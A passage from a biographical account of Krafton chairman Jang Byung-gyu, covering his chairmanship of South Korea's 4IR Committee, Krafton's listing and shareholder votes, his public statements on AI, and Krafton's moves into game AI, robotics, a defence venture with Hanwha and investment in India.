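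Moon set out his own AI policy on 28 October 2019, three days after the committee published its recommendations. His speech opens the English edition of the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He promised 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, 50% more than the year before. He also promised a system of "approve first, regulate later" and said he would work with the Assembly to pass the three data bills by the end of the year, a deadline they missed by a few days. On the day of the speech, prosecutors charged Tada's executives with running an illegal taxi business.

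The full strategy followed in December. It had three parts, on building an AI industry, using AI widely and keeping it "people-centered". It also gave the 4IR Committee a new role as the national AI committee, coordinating the ministries' work in the field. Jang left two months later, so this job fell to Yoon Sung-ro, an AI expert.

The strategy discusses the effect on jobs at some length, citing a McKinsey forecast that South Korea would lose 7 million existing jobs by 2030 and gain 7.3 million new ones. It also cites two estimates of the share of Korean jobs open to automation, 22% from the consultancy PwC and about 10% from the OECD. A diagram adapted from the committee's own material compares machines replacing physical labour in the first industrial revolution with AI replacing intellectual labour now. The sources consulted contain no remarks by Jang himself from this period on AI ethics,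 safety or job losses.

### Assessment and closure

The committee assessed Jang's two terms in April 2020, when his successor presented plans for the third. Bu reports in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response* that the committee credited itself with the social consensus behind the Data 3 Acts, but admitted that it had failed to lead discussion of sensitive issues such as Tada and had done little to change government policy. New leaders often find fault with their predecessors, and criticising the first two terms made the case for changes in the third. But Jang agreed with the committee about Tada when he apologised a week later, and the rest of the record supports the broader criticism.

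Yoon Sung-ro planned to issue recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, so that ministries could use them when drafting policy. He also planned a department to run the hackathons and follow up their results. These plans addressed the weak connection between agreements and ministries' actions, but not poor attendance, which a change of chair could not solve. At the seventh hackathon, in July 2020, participants made progress on rehabilitation robots and on using empty rural houses as lodgings. The talks on telemedicine stalled because the Korean Medical Association stayed away, as did the Ministry of Health and Welfare, Cho reports in *Rehabilitation and Care Robot Pilot Project Gains Momentum*.

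Several critics thought the president should have chaired the committee. Block Media reported analysts saying so after the first year, in an article that also criticized the committee for leaving blockchain and cryptocurrency off its agenda. Shin made the same argument in 2022. Moon's authority would probably have persuaded the health ministry to join discussions, but it is less clear that it would have persuaded the taxi drivers, who had already refused to meet his government and party.

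Shin went further and called the committee's results disastrous, citing a 2021 ranking by the business school IMD that placed South Korea 49th of 64 countries on government regulation and labour market flexibility. The Japan Science and Technology Agency found remarkable progress in research and technology over roughly the same years. Neither assessment is much use for judging Jang, because national rankings depend on decades of law and investment, and a committee without a vote or a sizable budget could hardly have raised or lowered them.

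By 2021 the government had strengthened the committee, giving it oversight of national data policy and making the prime minister co-chair alongside Yoon Sung-ro. But Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative who became president in May 2022, planned to reduce the number of presidential committees from about 20 to five, and the 4IR Committee closed that year.

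## Chairing Krafton's board and speaking about AI, 2020 to 2026

Jang remained chairman of Krafton throughout his time at the 4IR Committee, which he left in February 2020. Kim Chang-han, who had led the development of PUBG, became chief executive that year. Kang writes that Jang returned to front-line management, but Kim has run the company since then and has announced most of its AI plans. Krafton's announcements about AI are therefore weak evidence of Jang's own views.

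### The board and the chief executive

The chair leads the board of directors, which approves a company's largest decisions and can replace the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. At Krafton's annual shareholders' meeting in March 2026, its head of human resources, Han So-young, said that Jang contributed to decisions on long-term strategy and major issues but not to daily management, according to Lee Ho-jung of Digital Today.

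Before that meeting, Krafton listed seven directors: Jang, Kim and five independent directors. Jang, an executive director, sat on the nominations and governance committee and the environmental and social committee. Each also had two independent directors, one of whom was its chair. Jang did not sit on the audit or pay committees.

Jang's shares probably give him more power than his committee seats, because shareholders elect the directors. The latest available figure for his stake is the 14.4% that Cho and Lee reported in July 2022. It may be somewhat higher now, mainly because Krafton cancels the shares it buys back, which raises the percentage held by everyone who does not sell. Jang also bought about 10 billion won of shares before the 2026 meeting, but that is only around 0.1% of a company worth more than 10 trillion won.

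### The stock market listing

Krafton applied in 2021 to list on KOSPI, South Korea's main stock market. Fortune (2021) reports that Krafton's filing showed an operating profit of 774 billion won on revenue of 1.67 trillion won for 2020, and that the vast majority of both came from one game, PUBG.

Krafton first proposed a market value of 35 trillion won, according to Kang. The Financial Supervisory Service, which reviews companies' share-offering documents, asked for a correction, and Krafton cut the offer price by more than 10%. The final price was 498,000 won. The shares still fell when trading began on 10 August 2021. The encyclopedia entry *Chang Byung-gyu* lists a Forbes article from that day, headlined "Despite IPO Tumble", that described Jang as now worth billions.

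Krafton's share price recovered to 580,000 won on 17 November 2021 but later fell to 282,500 won, according to Asia News Network's *With fresh IPO capital, Krafton looks into metaverse, NFT and C2E*. To reassure investors, Jang bought 35,000 shares for about 10 billion won in four purchases starting on 24 February 2022. Those shares were worth about 8 billion won in March 2026, when the price was around 230,000 won.

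Before the listing, Jang also promised to give his own shares to employees outside South Korea because they could not join the company's share ownership programme, according to Krafton (2021). The gift was worth up to $89 million and included people who joined before September 2021. He had done something similar for First Snow's employees in 2006. Recipients could still gain from their free shares after the price fell, but investors who bought at the offer price and kept their shares had lost more than half their money by March 2026.

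In the week of the listing, Jang called for legal reform in an interview with Bloomberg. WN Hub's *Krafton Founder* (2021), which summarised the interview on 12 August, reports his view that government investment in the internet in the 1990s had helped create many of the country's game companies, but that the legal system now held them back abroad. It calls that system "clan"-like, probably a reference to the chaebol. If so, Jang's point would be that laws written with the chaebol in mind do not suit companies like his. The summary does not name any law he wanted to change, so his proposal is hard to assess.

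### The 2026 vote

Shareholders reappointed Jang and Kim on 24 March 2026. Holders of 74.9% of the voting shares took part, and every proposal passed. Neither Lee nor The Asia Business Daily's *Krafton Enters Third Term Under CEO Changhan Kim* (2026) gives a percentage for Jang. At the previous vote, in 2023, 97.07% supported Jang and 98.5% supported Kim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In Response to Stock Price Decline Criticism*. Jang's own shares help explain such results. If he still held 14.4% in 2026 and voted all of it, he cast almost a fifth of the votes.

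The mood at the meeting was worse than the result suggests. Krafton had just reported record revenue of 3.33 trillion won for 2025, but its shares traded at less than half their offer price. Shareholders complained that managers earned tens of billions of won without producing a new hit, and one brought up the risk of lawsuits over the games inZOI and Subnautica. Han replied that the published pay figures included rewards for past performance and shares tied to conditions such as the company's market value.

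Jang did not attend the shareholders' meeting. One shareholder asked why he had missed a vote on his own reappointment, and why he should stay on the board when founders elsewhere were stepping back. Han said Jang had an unavoidable commitment and that shareholders' meetings would allow online attendance from 2027. The change would not oblige Jang to take questions. The chief financial officer said Jang had bought shares before the meeting to show support for the company's five-year plan.

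Kim admitted that the criticism about new games was hard to dispute. It has since become somewhat less convincing. 정 (2026) reports in *크래프톤, 누적 최대 실적…"신작 확대·펍지 10주년 콘텐츠로 성장 이어간다"* that Subnautica 2 had sold more than 5 million copies by November. Krafton's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 50.9% to 3.63 trillion won, while revenue from PUBG rose only 11%, so most of the growth came from elsewhere. Operating profit rose only 13.8%, which means the new revenue was much less profitable than the old.

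### Jang's statements on AI

Jang gave his fullest argument about AI in the July 2022 interview with Cho and Lee, who asked which technologies South Korea should concentrate on. He favoured robotics and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, over cloud computing. He said Amazon and Microsoft were already far ahead in the cloud because a good service depends on its software and they had the best engineers. He added that robotics could build on South Korea's strength in manufacturing.

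The interviewers objected that American companies dominated deep learning too. Jang answered that it might look too late to compete in the underlying technology, but that "its applications are boundless". His example was text-to-speech software, which reads written words aloud and which Krafton was reportedly using in a new project. A company can build a good product on a model that someone else trained if it knows its customers well or has data that others lack. But the model's owner can raise its price or copy the product, so Korean companies would still be at some disadvantage to the Americans.

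At the time, AI was a small part of Krafton's business. Jang said that more than 90% of the company's investment went into developing games and that all its revenue came from distributing them.

Jang spoke again about South Korea's industrial future on 22 July 2024, in a lecture for the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, which had just made him a full member. The Asia Business Daily's *Krafton Jang Byung-gyu* (2024) reports that he expected advanced manufacturing and global services to become the core of Korean industry, because the country has few natural resources and a fairly small population. He also called it urgent to secure talented people. This fits his case for robotics, but the article contains no statement about AI. *Jang Byung-kyu, Chairman of Krafton, communicates with students at Kookmin University* (이, 2025), which covers an April 2025 lecture on identity, motivation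 and success, does not contain one either.

On 7 June 2026 Jang met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a PUBG fan event in a Seoul internet café. *장병규 크래프톤 의장, 젠슨 황과 회동* (문, 2026) reports that they agreed to speed up their companies' cooperation on AI and discussed robotics in depth. Jang said publicly that Krafton would work with Nvidia to create new experiences in AI as well as games.

The Wall Street Journal interviewed Jang on 8 September 2026, Korean time. *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "펍지 다음은 AI·IP 확장"* (정, 2026), a report for the news agency Newspim, quotes him in its headline as saying that AI and the expansion of intellectual property come after PUBG. Intellectual property here means game worlds and characters that a company can reuse in sequels and other products. Korean headlines often shorten quotations, so the headline is better evidence of his priorities than of his exact words. The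 report describes Krafton's strategy as seeking growth in these two areas.

Jang went further in his speech to start-up founders on 28 October 2026. According to 곽, he said that Krafton was "pursuing new AI businesses" in addition to games and physical AI (AI that acts in the physical world, mainly through robots). He called this a challenge meant to open possibilities beyond the company's existing business, but did not say what the new businesses were.

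Apart from Jang's speech, ZDNet Korea also reports a statement by Krafton that it plans to extend its technology and experience from games into AI and keep investing in people and originality. ZDNet Korea and Newsway both attribute their news of the speech to Krafton, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

Two weeks later, on 10 November, Kim was asked when the AI investments would pay off. He said he was considering businesses that could produce real sales sooner, even if they were small. Krafton would announce its full AI strategy separately, after settling it internally, so Jang had announced a direction before the company had a plan ready to publish.

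Reports of Jang's interviews, lectures and speeches since 2020 include no statement by him on AI regulation, AI safety or AI's effect on jobs. His 2021 call for legal reform concerned companies expanding abroad, and his comments on talent did not address AI replacing workers.

### AI in games and in the company

Krafton's work on AI began before its listing. The Asia Business Daily's *Krafton Passes Preliminary Listing Review*, from June 2021, mentions the company's purchase of the messaging app Between and its work with the start-up VoyagerX as part of its investment in deep learning. The best-known result so far is PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate built with Nvidia's technology. It uses a small language model that runs on the player's machine, so the game does not have to wait for a remote server to answer each request.

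In July 2026 Seong Jun-sik (성준식), who heads Krafton's research on AI for games, said that players dislike bots that are too good. *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (곽, 2026) reports that his team was developing Ally at several levels, from filling empty places in a match to playing as well as a person. Krafton also uses AI in e-sports and to fight cheating. Inven Global's *AI for Games* (2026) describes a broader programme that Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, presented the same month. It includes game-making tools and interactive world models, which are neural networks that generate a game's world as the player moves through it. These models could do some of the work of a conventional game engine.

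Kim declared Krafton an "AI-first" company on 23 October 2025. He wanted to automate routine work with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. KoreaGameDesk reports that Krafton committed $69.7 million to a cluster of graphics processors, the chips that train and run neural networks, and $20.8 million a year to staff training and AI use. Sports Kyunghyang's *Krafton to develop 26 new titles for the ‘post-PUBG’ era* puts the cluster's cost at 100 billion won, or about $75 million, for 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips. The two dollar figures are almost certainly conversions of the same sum in won. Krafton planned to start the cluster in the first half of 2026.

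The declaration came at an awkward time for employees. Krafton had announced a hiring freeze and a voluntary resignation programme three months before it appointed Lee, according to a headline reproduced in Borecraft's *Krafton’s new chief AI officer says the company ‘uses AI’*. Lee responded that Krafton used AI to "amplify human imagination and creativity, not replace it".

Later hiring gives some support to that answer. *채용 늘린 크래프톤* (김, 2026) reports that recruitment had more than doubled in two years by July 2026. In October Krafton announced its largest intake of new recruits, more than 100 people who can use AI well, across every type of job (정, 2026, *크래프톤, 'AI Native' 신입 100명 이상 채용…역대 최대 규모*). But total employment also depends on how many people leave, and new hiring does little for employees who felt pressure to resign. No source reports that Jang decided on the freeze or the resignation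 programme.

### Robots and defence

Krafton's robotics company, Ludo Robotics, is a subsidiary in the United States. In late 2025, Krafton applied for the trademark, which covers industrial robots and humanoid robots with AI. Reports differ on whether the company was founded in 2025 or early 2026. Lee is chief technology officer of Ludo Robotics and chief AI officer of Krafton.

Games are useful for robotics because a robot can practise in a simulated world. A real robot learning to lift a box can drop it or damage itself, and each attempt takes time. In a simulation, thousands of copies can try at once, and the software can transfer what they learn to a real machine. Game developers already know how to build worlds with objects, physics and characters. But physics in a game only has to look right, and a robot that trains with inaccurate weights or friction may learn a grip that fails in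 a factory.

Rivals have had the same idea. 정 (2026), in *국내 게임업계, 피지컬AI 기술 개발 속도…가상 AI 훈련 초점*, reports that NCSoft's AI subsidiary had joined a government project on models for robots and planned to test them in steelworks, chip plants and airports. In February 2026, Krafton was still studying its options in robotics. It was also a core member of SK Telecom's team in the science ministry's project to develop a South Korean foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The team's model is A.X K1. Krafton has since started building on its own model, Raon, for business outside games. This work goes beyond the applications Jang recommended in 2022 and into the underlying technology, where he acknowledged that it might look too late to compete.

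In March 2026 Krafton agreed to develop physical AI with Hanwha Aerospace, a Korean arms and aircraft-engine maker, and to set up a joint venture. Kim said he wanted it to become "a global defense technology company like Anduril", an American maker of autonomous weapons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did Game Company Krafton Join Forces with a Defense Firm?* The agreement provides for up to $1 billion in future investment.

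PC Gamer called the plan alarming and joked that the companies were "inventing terminators". The companies said they wanted to expand the physical AI ecosystem and strengthen their technology, but that aim does not address how much control people would have over the weapons. Kim and Lee made the public statements. Jang had based his 2022 case for robotics on manufacturing, and no source attributes the Hanwha deal to him.

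### India

Jang represented Krafton at a meeting with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, in New Delhi on 4 September 2026, where they discussed games, technology and digital entertainment. *Krafton chair meets Modi as India investment reaches $500m* (Lim, 2026) reports that the company had invested about $250 million in India and had promised another $250 million over the next three to four years. The $500 million in the title therefore includes money that Krafton had not yet spent.

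Krafton set up a separate $670 million fund with Naver and the financial group Mirae Asset to expand investment in India. Lim does not say how much of it comes from Krafton or how much the fund has invested, so adding it to Krafton's own $500 million would be misleading. Krafton wants to invest in Indian games and start-ups and extend its investments to AI and robotics, but the report gives no amount for AI alone.

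Jang said Krafton's investment reflected "long-term confidence in India" and promised to work with local developers on technologies for users around the world. The company has bought Nautilus Mobile, the Indian studio behind the Real Cricket games, and trains developers at its own academy. Its next product for the country is a smaller version of mobile PUBG for people with little data or storage space. By November, 14 million people had registered for it on Google Play before its planned release on 10 December 2026.
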